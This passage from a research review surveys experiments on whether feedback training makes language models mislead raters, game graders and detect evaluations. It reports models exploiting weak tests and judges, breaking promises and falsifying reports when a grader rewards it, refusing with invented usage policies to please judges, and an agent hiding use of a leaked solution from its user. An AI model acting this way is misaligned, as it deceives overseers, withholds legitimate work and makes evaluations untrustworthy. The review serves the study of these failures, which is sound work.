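The experiment may exaggerate what ordinary feedback training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen's code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. About 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward models never saw the story. When the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the model could improve its score only by sounding right.

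When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in Wen's experiment. The trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the scorer the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell.

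Another experiment used the new model with the old shortened stories. The model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The text missing from those stories therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, and the change of model or the added reasoning must explain part of the rest.

This is a serious objection, but it applies to only one of the three setups, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters. The task-specific reward model had the same blind spot, so that result is also in doubt. In the programming setup, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which might have encouraged dense programs. Nobody has shown that fixing these problems removes the effect. Wen's team replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real raters often have to judge without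 seeing everything.

Real people still accepted more wrong answers after model training, but the objection makes this result much less informative about models whose developers give them and their scorers the text they need. Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated therapy patients, and the three critics accept that training on user feedback has already misled people in practice. They question how strongly this happens with annotators.

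### How much of the sycophancy comes from feedback?

Williams and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues (2022), which found that language models tended to confirm users' beliefs and gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributed. Sharma and colleagues added to that evidence a year later. But in a finished model, the tendency could have come from any stage of training.

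Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, including those of OLMo-3 and Tülu-3. In a typical trial, the model reads about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict for it, either "wrong" or "acceptable." The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The paper measures yielding by how much more often the model abandons its first verdict after the opposite opinion than after the neutral remark. For example, rates of 80% and 30% would give a score of 50 points.

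For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, this measure rose from 24 to 59 points before feedback training began. The rise came early in a middle stage of training, when the developers added data that included instructions. Across 29 training histories, later training typically changed the measure by only about 11 points, in either direction. One version of OLMo-3 became less yielding, and another, trained to reason at length, became more yielding.

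Feedback training therefore doesn't create most of the yielding in these models, but it does help determine which questions they yield on. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions the finished Tülu-3 8B would yield on, after accounting for how it answered each one without pressure. Predictions based on a version saved after training on preferred and rejected responses removed 85% of the remaining error. Predictions based on a model built from the same starting point by a different route removed only 19%. On the peanut question, the opposing opinion raised one such model's chance of changing its verdict from 12% to 94%, and another's from 49% to 60%.

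Auditing is harder because results from one model may not carry over to a close relative. For Tülu-3 70B, 90% of the questions found most sensitive to pressure in the model's previous version were also among the most sensitive in the finished model, compared with 50% of those identified using a relative. A contrast test could vary the right trait in the user and still fail because it uses the wrong questions.

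Huang and Cai varied the questions and the users' opinions, but not the kind of person asking. Their results therefore show that training shapes where a model yields, but do not show that it learns which people to please. Feedback is also not the only cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations set part of the pattern. Every trial required a choice between two fixed verdicts, which leaves out the praise and reassurance a model might offer in a longer conversation.

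### Giving a model more insight into its listener

Neither Williams's team nor Wen's compared a model that reads raters well with one that reads them badly. Han, Liu and You (2025) came closer in *ToMAP*, a persuasion experiment in which they trained small models to argue for a claim with a language model that initially disagreed. The reward depended on how much the listener's stated agreement with the claim increased.

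One version of each persuader received only this training. The other also had to list likely objections to the claim, and a separate program estimated how strongly the listener currently agreed with each objection. This version's prompt included the objections and estimates during both training and testing. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, over three sets of topics.

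| Listener | Qwen persuader, no aids | Qwen persuader, with aids | Llama persuader, no aids | Llama persuader, with aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, used in training | 14.7 | 19.2 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1, new | 12.9 | 11.3 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Phi-4, new | 16.2 | 22.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

The aids helped both persuaders against the listener they had trained with. This supports the reward link, because a model with more information about its evaluator's beliefs earned more reward under the same kind of training. Han and colleagues also found that the untrained model couldn't use the information effectively, so reinforcement learning may teach a model to act on what it knows about a listener. Results with new listeners were less consistent, and one persuader did worse against Llama 3.1.

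The aided persuader still had its extra information during the test, so its advantage may have come from that information rather than from learning to read people. Persuading someone of a claim also isn't necessarily the same as seeking their approval, and nobody measured whether the aids made manipulation harder to notice.

### Larger models

Model size is a rough proxy for skill at modeling raters, since larger models tend to be better at many things. Williams and colleagues repeated their training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behavior rose substantially in these too. They tuned these runs less carefully than the originals, so differences between the sizes would be hard to interpret. Results from small models can also fail to hold for large ones. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared 56 models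 and found that the effect of instruction tuning on sycophancy about facts reversed with model size.

More systematic comparisons of model size used automated graders, and their results conflict. Beigi, Jin and Huang (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026) trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. They showed each model programs that passed these tests but failed the task, and counted how often it recognized the failure, predicted that the tests would accept the program and explained why. They also measured how often the model wrote such programs itself.

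| Model size | Understood the gap in the tests | Exploited the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

The two rates rise together, as the chain of four links would predict. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions, exploited a weak grader at comparable rates. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed the reward less, though even the best combination of size, reward and training data left a gaming rate of 11.9%. A larger model is better both at doing the task honestly and at exploiting the scorer, so its behavior probably depends on which is easier to improve.

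Reasoning before answering may affect how soon a model games a reward more than how much it eventually does so. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) planted a reward that was easy to game. Models that reasoned first exploited it sooner than models that didn't, but both eventually exploited it almost as much as possible.

A model can also understand a grader without exploiting it. After the same training, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B in Beigi and colleagues' experiment understood the gap in the tests 82% of the time but exploited the tests only 48% of the time. It understood the gap more often than the 14-billion-parameter model in the table. Beigi and colleagues think its earlier safety training partly held the exploitation back.

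## Training experiments with automated graders

Beigi and colleagues found that larger models were better at recognizing the gaps in a set of software tests and exploited them more often. A model could exploit these gaps out of habit, because a certain kind of program has always passed. Or it could keep track of what its grader rewards and change its behavior whenever that seems to change. The second behavior, reward-seeking, is closer to what the argument about theory of mind predicts. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, built their contrast test to measure reward-seeking.

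### Why a reward-seeking model can look well-intentioned

As with Cotra's two strategies, a model that does what its developer wants and one that only follows its grader behave the same when the grader rewards what the developer wants. If honest progress reports earn full marks, both models write them, so training has nothing to correct in the second. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developer doesn't want, or when the second model believes it does.

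Occasionally a prompt exposes the difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained apparently stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But a capable model may disbelieve such a prompt or recognize it as a test.

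### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training, using a method they call contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning. Synthetic documents are invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a claim as true. A model trained on enough of them tends to act as if the claim were true, even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The documents concerned four authorities whose preferences might guide a model. These were the automated grader that scores code during training, the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law, included as a comparison because it should matter little. Each authority had a preference about Python style, on choices that have no right answer. One choice was whether to build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a for-loop. The other two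 were between single and double quotation marks, and between catching errors and letting the program stop.

For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents. One copy of the model under study then trained on documents in which, for example, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy trained on documents with those preferences reversed. The documents describe what each authority wants but never how AI models respond, because a model might otherwise imitate behavior it had read about.

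The two authorities had to disagree because models otherwise assumed they agreed. In one early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership received documents in which EU law favored comprehensions and the leadership had no stated preference. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions.

The measure compares how often the two copies use a style f. Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be the share of programs with that style from the copy that believes the grader G prefers f and the other authority D prefers the opposite. Let R(G_¬f, D_f) be the share from the other copy. The log-odds gap is

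Δ_f = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Suppose each copy writes 300 programs, and 240 of the first copy's programs and 90 of the second's have the style. The logit of a 0% or 100% share is infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary program with the style and one without it to each copy's count. The shares become 241/302 and 91/302, their logits are about 1.37 and −0.84, and the gap is about 2.2. This means the odds that a program has the style are about nine times as high for the first copy as for the second.

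The raw difference of 50 percentage points is easier to read, but raw differences understate changes in styles that a model already uses nearly all the time. A rise from 96% to 99% is much smaller in percentage points than a rise from 50% to 80%, yet each multiplies the odds by about four.

### Checking the method on models with known targets

Højmark and colleagues tested whether the gap measures what it should by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please one authority each: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version followed its own authority's preferences in every pairing. For example, when the grader and users swapped preferences, the grader-pleasing version's rate of using comprehensions changed by 81 points.

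The method worked less well for the user-pleasing version. On three other sets of coding tasks, that version leaned slightly toward the grader when the grader and users disagreed. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and the user-pleasing training was the least effective. The gap had still moved toward users compared with the original. The researchers' explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

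A second check used models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Redwood had rewarded a copy of gpt-oss-120b for passing software tests until it learned to edit the test files. Swapping the grader's preference with another authority's changed the use of comprehensions by 33 points on average in the original model and by 86 points in Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the change rose from 2 points to only 15. This fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training, although documents about OpenAI may also have had less effect on a model from another company.

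Redwood's training didn't involve Python style, and the documents never mentioned editing test files, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than one way of cheating. After the training, it was far more willing to adopt whatever it believed the grader liked, including a style that made no difference to the task. This is good evidence for the targeting link, at least for automated graders.

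### Reward-seeking during the training of o3

The researchers also measured four saved versions of o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each version to cover every style, every pair of authorities and both directions of disagreement. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The training therefore seems to have made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority it had read about. The gap in the grader's favor clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

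Coding style is harmless, so the researchers ran another test in which pleasing the grader meant breaking a promise. The model couldn't finish a programming task without a restricted tool, and a supervisor would grant the necessary access only if the model promised never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leaders who demand honesty, and the other swapped what the grader and the leaders wanted. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

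| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task kept lying, while the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, even the set in which the grader rewarded finishing the task. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty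 made honesty more prominent for the model, regardless of who asked for it. Comparing the two copies with each other largely removes this effect, whereas comparing either copy with the original would not.

The 9% is as worrying for detection as the 87%. An evaluator who tested only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would have found it fairly honest, with no way of knowing that its honesty depended on the reward.

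Reading the model's reasoning would have helped only partly. In one transcript, the late version's reasoning covers what the leadership wants and how the grader will probably score the task, and ends with a decision to deceive the supervisor. But on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. So at least some of those actions came without stated reasoning about the grader.

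### How far to trust these results

Højmark and colleagues chose coding because its tasks give clear cues about what will earn a high score, developers train models on it heavily, and models already cheat on coding tasks. Reward-seeking should therefore be easiest to find in coding. They caution that a model trained on conversations may be most aware of evaluators in conversations, and their experiment can't show whether o3 would adapt to a human rater in the same way.

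The experiment also did not test whether models form accurate beliefs about their graders, because the researchers supplied those beliefs. It therefore provides evidence about what models do with a prediction, but little about how accurately they predict graders.

The researchers list several weaknesses in their work. All the evidence about changes during training comes from one run of one family of models. They also had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked, so if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, it would be unclear whether the model or the recipe was responsible. Most results rest on a single fine-tuned copy per condition. When they repeated one condition five times with an earlier recipe, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

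Later versions of o3 might also be better at absorbing documents, or might reason for longer and so recall more of them. The researchers examined these explanations and concluded that none accounts for the growth. The gaps in pairings without the grader changed little, which also counts against these explanations, because better recall of documents should have widened those gaps too.

A harder objection is that part of the documents' story may have been implausible. A code grader might well check for quotation marks, but a company's executives are unlikely to care much about them. A model might side with the grader just because that part of the story makes more sense. This could inflate the gap in any one version, but it could explain the gap's growth across versions only if later versions were also better at spotting the implausible part, which is possible. The objection applies less to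 the promise test, since a company's leaders might easily care about honesty.

Finally, the o3 versions had no safety training, and the released o3 may have behaved better. However, the original gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released before anyone trained it to cheat, already favored the grader. This is some evidence that the problem can persist in a released model.

### A user who claims to be a grader

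In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether a model can learn to respond differently to a user who claims to be one of its raters. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of the model in the previous experiment. Each training request appeared both by itself and after an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be John, one of the human graders on the model's training run. John says he gives low scores to hedging and partial answers, and asks the model not to tell OpenAI about the conversation.

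A language model scored how fully each response delivered what the user asked for. When a harmful request came without John's paragraph, the researchers reversed the score to favor refusals. Training therefore rewarded harmful answers only when the user claimed to be a grader.

Before training, the model gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests, with or without the paragraph. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, it answered 96% of them harmfully with the paragraph and under 1% without it. The reasoning before 94% of the harmful answers included the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply, and the reasoning before 22% included the possibility that the conversation was a test.

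Partway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to up to a third of the requests that came without the paragraph, but that rate later fell. The model first learned a fairly general habit and then restricted it to the users for whom it was rewarded, as one would expect from the argument about simple habits. The habit also carried over to a paraphrase that avoided the original trigger words, and carried over less to versions in which the user denied being a grader, so the model was responding at least partly to the paragraph's meaning.

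However, the researchers directly rewarded this distinction, and they trained the model only once. Like the simulated users who preferred red, John's paragraph was a reliable marker that the model could learn without any insight into people. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target apparent raters almost perfectly, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would teach it to. The behavior was also easy to catch. The scoring model never saw the reasoning, so the model being trained had no incentive to hide its motive there, and anyone who deleted John's paragraph and asked again would have seen a completely different answer.

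### When other judges score the same answers

A model may adapt to graders in general without distinguishing between them. To test whether it adapts to a particular grader, researchers can train it against one language-model judge and have other judges score the results. If the gain disappears with the other judges, the model has learned something specific to the first. If the gain persists, the answers may be better or the judges may share a weakness, and researchers can tell which only by checking the answers against the truth.

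Most of the gain often persists when a different judge scores the answers. *How2Everything* (2026) trained three models against one judge to write how-to instructions, and that judge's scores rose by 10 to 13 points. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the judges, the gains were 64% to 105% as large. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that gains from training on an expert-based scoring guide also persisted when two judges from other model families scored the answers without the guide.

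*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used an optimizer and one company's judges to improve a research assistant's instructions, leaving its internal parameters unchanged. The assistant's score rose by 0.069 with those judges and by 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company. The comparison covers only 12 tasks, but if the assistant had adapted to the original judges, the gain would have been larger with them.

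Problems with definite answers show more clearly what a model has learned. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model solve school math problems, judge its own solutions and train on the verdicts. The share of solutions it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%, but only about 20% were actually correct, both before and after training. Zhou then gave the wrong solutions to other judges. The last column of the table shows the rise in each judge's acceptance rate as a percentage of the largest rise possible, so a judge that went from accepting 60% of wrong solutions to 80% would get 50%.

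| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 17% |

The wrong answers became more convincing to every judge, so the model had not just learned one judge's quirks. But they were much less convincing to Llama, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to the training judge or to judges like it. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's leniency did not change, so the judge's reward made the errors more convincing.

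Zhou's main experiment used an answer format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. When the model could reason, it was right far more often, and the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. The judge can overrate a model only on wrong answers, so fooling the judge can raise approval less when the model is usually right.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used separate judges that stayed fixed during training. Against one of them, the smaller of two Qwen models raised its approval rate from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers that won approval were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. One answer does every step correctly until the end, where it adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

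A Llama judge then scored wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge raised Llama's acceptance by 5% for one of the trained models and lowered it by 18% for the other, on the measure in the last column of the table. Answers that had fooled stronger Qwen judges raised it by 7% to 36%, though some of the answers behind the higher figures were actually correct. An answer may fool a weak judge by exploiting flaws peculiar to that judge, but it needs to be more broadly convincing to fool a strong one. Wang's data don't show whether this explains the difference, because the types of mistake looked similar for weak and strong judges.

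Wang also compared a model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 1.5 billion. The larger model did not consistently fool the same judges sooner or more thoroughly. How thoroughly the models fooled a judge depended more on how well that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison does not support the idea that a more capable model will automatically exploit a given judge more successfully, though two very small models are weak evidence about current ones.

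### A gain that transfers and is still worthless

A method can score well with several judges without producing anything a person would want. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, then used these smaller judges to train other models.

Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Models trained against them got higher and higher scores from their own judge but eventually lower scores from the reference judge, so they had clearly adapted to one evaluator. Other judges reasoned before scoring, and models trained against them also scored well with the reference judge.

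The answers show that the second result was not a real improvement, although it looked like one. One of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark. The model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons, even though anyone who had asked for a story would have noticed at once that the model hadn't written one.

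The trick probably worked on the reference judge partly because the reasoning judges had learned from that judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that this step was essential to the high scores. It can't explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training.

People may share these weaknesses. In a disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues that used reading questions, training a language model against a reward model also led human readers to accept more wrong answers.

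### Which of a judge's opinions carry over to new questions

All these comparisons test whether a gain carries over to other judges. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether what a model learns from its judge carries over to other questions. In 814 training runs with their two main models, a model answered short factual questions or said "I don't know." It earned 1 point if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for saying "I don't know."

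Lenient judges accepted some wrong answers, and the models learned to repeat them. On the training questions, the judge that had trained a model accepted that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorized specific errors that their judge accepted, and had learned almost nothing general about which errors it would miss.

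A judge's pattern of grading across a whole category of questions carried over much better to new questions. One judge accepted only answers that it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer. The training set included 12 questions about capitals of former states that a Llama model had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model responded "I don't know" to 98% of the 187 questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly and that were not in the training set. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day countries.

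The model could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give, getting 94% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know." It had refused because answers of that kind had scored badly. Refusing raised its score from the judge but made it less useful.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the 12 former-state capitals. When none of the 12 were rejected, the Llama model refused to answer 31% of questions about new former-state capitals. It refused 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all 12 were. A few verdicts among the 750 training questions were enough to teach the model a rule about the whole category.

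The models also exaggerated their judges' preferences. One judge rejected 84% of the Llama model's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained against that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones. If insecure writers punish criticism only somewhat more than others do, a model might likewise learn to flatter nearly all of them and almost nobody else. Nobody has tested that analogy, though, and these experiments used only short factual answers.

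The usual summary numbers, accuracy and the overall rate of "I don't know", did not reveal the problem because both looked the same as after training with equally frequent random rejections. Only a breakdown by type of question showed that one type had almost disappeared. Using a different judge would not have been a reliable check either. Among judges from four developers, when one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

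## Observations of leading models in training and in use

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of their own models' reasoning during ordinary training, where no experimenter had planted a flaw. These accounts are mainly relevant to the first two links of the chain, prediction and reward, because they show models trying to work out how they will be scored. The scorer is nearly always an automated grader rather than a person.

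### Metagaming in o3

At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026) looked for metagaming in a stage of o3's capabilities training that came before any safety training. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as presented. For example, a model asked to fix a bug is metagaming if it starts wondering which hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

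Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it makes no judgment about whether it is being tested. A metagaming model might also recognize a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. A rise in metagaming therefore shows that models are trying to predict their evaluators, but it is weak evidence that their predictions are accurate.

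On safety tests not used in the training, the share of transcripts in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tests. More broadly defined metagaming, which a language model identified by reading the chain of thought, rose on both kinds of test. OpenAI has seen the same increase in more recent training runs.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked whether o3 metagamed more as training went on simply because it wrote more, which would make every topic come up more often. They used a test in which the model records values over a required limit and comes under pressure to falsify the log. Metagaming rose steadily during training while the length of the model's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so length can't explain the increase in that test.

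Another comparison suggests that o3's reasoning about being evaluated depended on its incentives. The model had to answer a set of questions and learned that it was being evaluated. In one version, developers would not deploy it if it scored above a threshold, and in the other, they would not deploy it if it scored below the threshold. During training, o3 reasoned more and more about the evaluation in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform, but not in the second. If training had only taught o3 to recognize tests, this reasoning should have increased in both versions.

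As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in its reasoning for whatever was judging it from outside the scenario. The researchers noticed these terms only after extensive manual review, and a search for "grader" would have missed them.

More reasoning about the evaluator did not always lead to worse behavior. In one test, o3 filled in a private survey about the powers it wanted, then had to give a copy to a safety board that could deny it those powers. During training, its reasoning covered a growing range of hypotheses about what the test rewarded, but it took misaligned actions (ones its developers would not want) about as often at the end as at the start.

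### What safety training removed

After this stage, o3 went through the rest of its training, including safety training, before its release. The table shows the share of transcripts with metagaming before and after.

| Test | Late in capabilities training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task, where the model may falsely claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
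| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions on the test in the last row also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether safety training had taught o3 to behave well for the right reasons or to stop writing down its metagaming. The better behavior is consistent with both explanations, because a model that had silently worked out what the test rewards would also leave the log alone.

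Metagaming more than doubled on the second test, where misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. It should have fallen on all three tests if safety training had removed o3's interest in graders or taught it to keep quiet about them everywhere. What o3 learned seems to have been specific to certain situations, which makes it hard to judge the model from only a few of them.

Filtering the training data may not help much either. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by a researcher, describes a safety-training experiment whose first stage excluded every example in which the model mentioned being evaluated. Such mentions still became more common over a short period of reinforcement learning. The talk also cites Anthropic's report of an increase during the training of Claude Opus 4.5, so this isn't limited to OpenAI.

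Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of employees' conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures are minimums because they include only metagaming that a model wrote down, a monitor flagged and a person confirmed.

### Claude and the unnamed grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes similar reasoning early in that model's training. Most of the examples involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. The prompts did not mention grading, but details such as a bare machine with only one usable application suggested that this was not an ordinary user.

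In one example, the model was adding a post to a business's social media scheduler. The user wanted no hashtags in the text because the business's tag belonged in its signature. The model decided whether to add the signature by listing what the grader would probably check.

In another example, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. A helpful assistant would have pointed this out. The model instead guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and wrote that it would have entered the past date if the browser had allowed it. This has the same structure as the Sally test, because the model had the real date but reasoned from the older one it supposed the grader was using. A grader's clock isn't a belief, but reasoning from it takes much the same skill.

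Anthropic found these cases concerning because they implied that the model was prioritizing the appearance of success over actual success. It saw no clear examples of such open reasoning in the finished model.

Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. At 50 random points in each episode, it used a tool to translate the model's internal activations into short English descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's own text did. In 0.5%, the model appeared to be adapting its behavior to game the grader, though that figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

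These rates are rough. They could be too high because the tool can produce false details, or too low because only 50 points were sampled. If a model registered its grader at 2% of the points in an episode, a sample of 50 would include none of those points about 36% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a more detailed study. The researchers studied a different version of the model from the one released, and only in coding tasks. They sorted the training tasks by how easily a model could exploit the language models that graded them. They then distinguished passive grader awareness, in which the model registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

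Most of the grader awareness was passive, and almost none of it appeared in the model's text. Passive and exploitative awareness were both more common in tasks with easily exploited graders, and exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. Both increased during training, passive awareness more so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes than the method that read the activations. A second way of reading the activations broadly agreed with the first, but a third failed to detect grader awareness, so measuring it is still far from routine.

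In one transcript showing exploitation, a coding agent was working on a project whose version history contained the finished solution. The task did not forbid looking at it. The agent used the solution, justified its choice as ordinary engineering, and gave the user a clean report that did not mention the solution, so a reader would have had nothing to object to. At the point where the agent justified its choice, the tool described reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice.'"

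### What happens when researchers suppress the awareness

To find out whether grader awareness changes what a model does, Anthropic weakened the internal representation of being graded while the model worked on tasks with easily exploited graders. Three habits became less common:

- flagging minor decisions as judgment calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
- announcing that it had followed the user's instructions

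The model's scores for behavior also fell. The content of its solutions seemed to change little, though the researchers did not measure this.

All three habits can make work look conscientious without making it better, so they count as approval-seeking. The experiment is the most direct evidence that a leading model seeks approval partly because it represents a grader, and it supports the reward link. The harm is slight because the habits concern presentation and because Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the awareness. Anthropic did not test whether strengthening the awareness would increase cheating.

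Grader awareness was low in transcripts from Anthropic employees' use of the model. That could mean the habits depend on a grader seeming to be present, so the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use. The habits became less common and the scores fell, but grader awareness declined only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the training prompts.

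Anthropic ran a similar experiment on evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8, using simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behavior. When the researchers weakened the model's representation of being tested, it deceived people more, cooperated more with misuse and left out more important information. But this also made the model's writing worse, and weakening unrelated representations had smaller effects in the same direction. Anthropic concludes only that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. If it does, the tests overstate how well the model behaves outside them.

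### Behaving better when someone is measuring

In simulated audits, newer Claude models more often treat the situation internally as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for the share of transcripts in which this happens.

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
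| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A language model produced these figures by scoring each transcript after another model had investigated it with interpretability tools. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or even in which direction. The table also can't be extended back to Mythos Preview. According to the summary *Section 4a*, that model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts, but considering the possibility is a lower bar than acting on it.

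According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rates of stated evaluation awareness that Apollo Research had seen. In its chain of thought, the model named Apollo and METR, another organization that tests AI models. Knowing who writes the tests is a step toward predicting what a particular evaluator wants, but models don't always use these names precisely. For example, o3 wrote "Redwood," after Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety.

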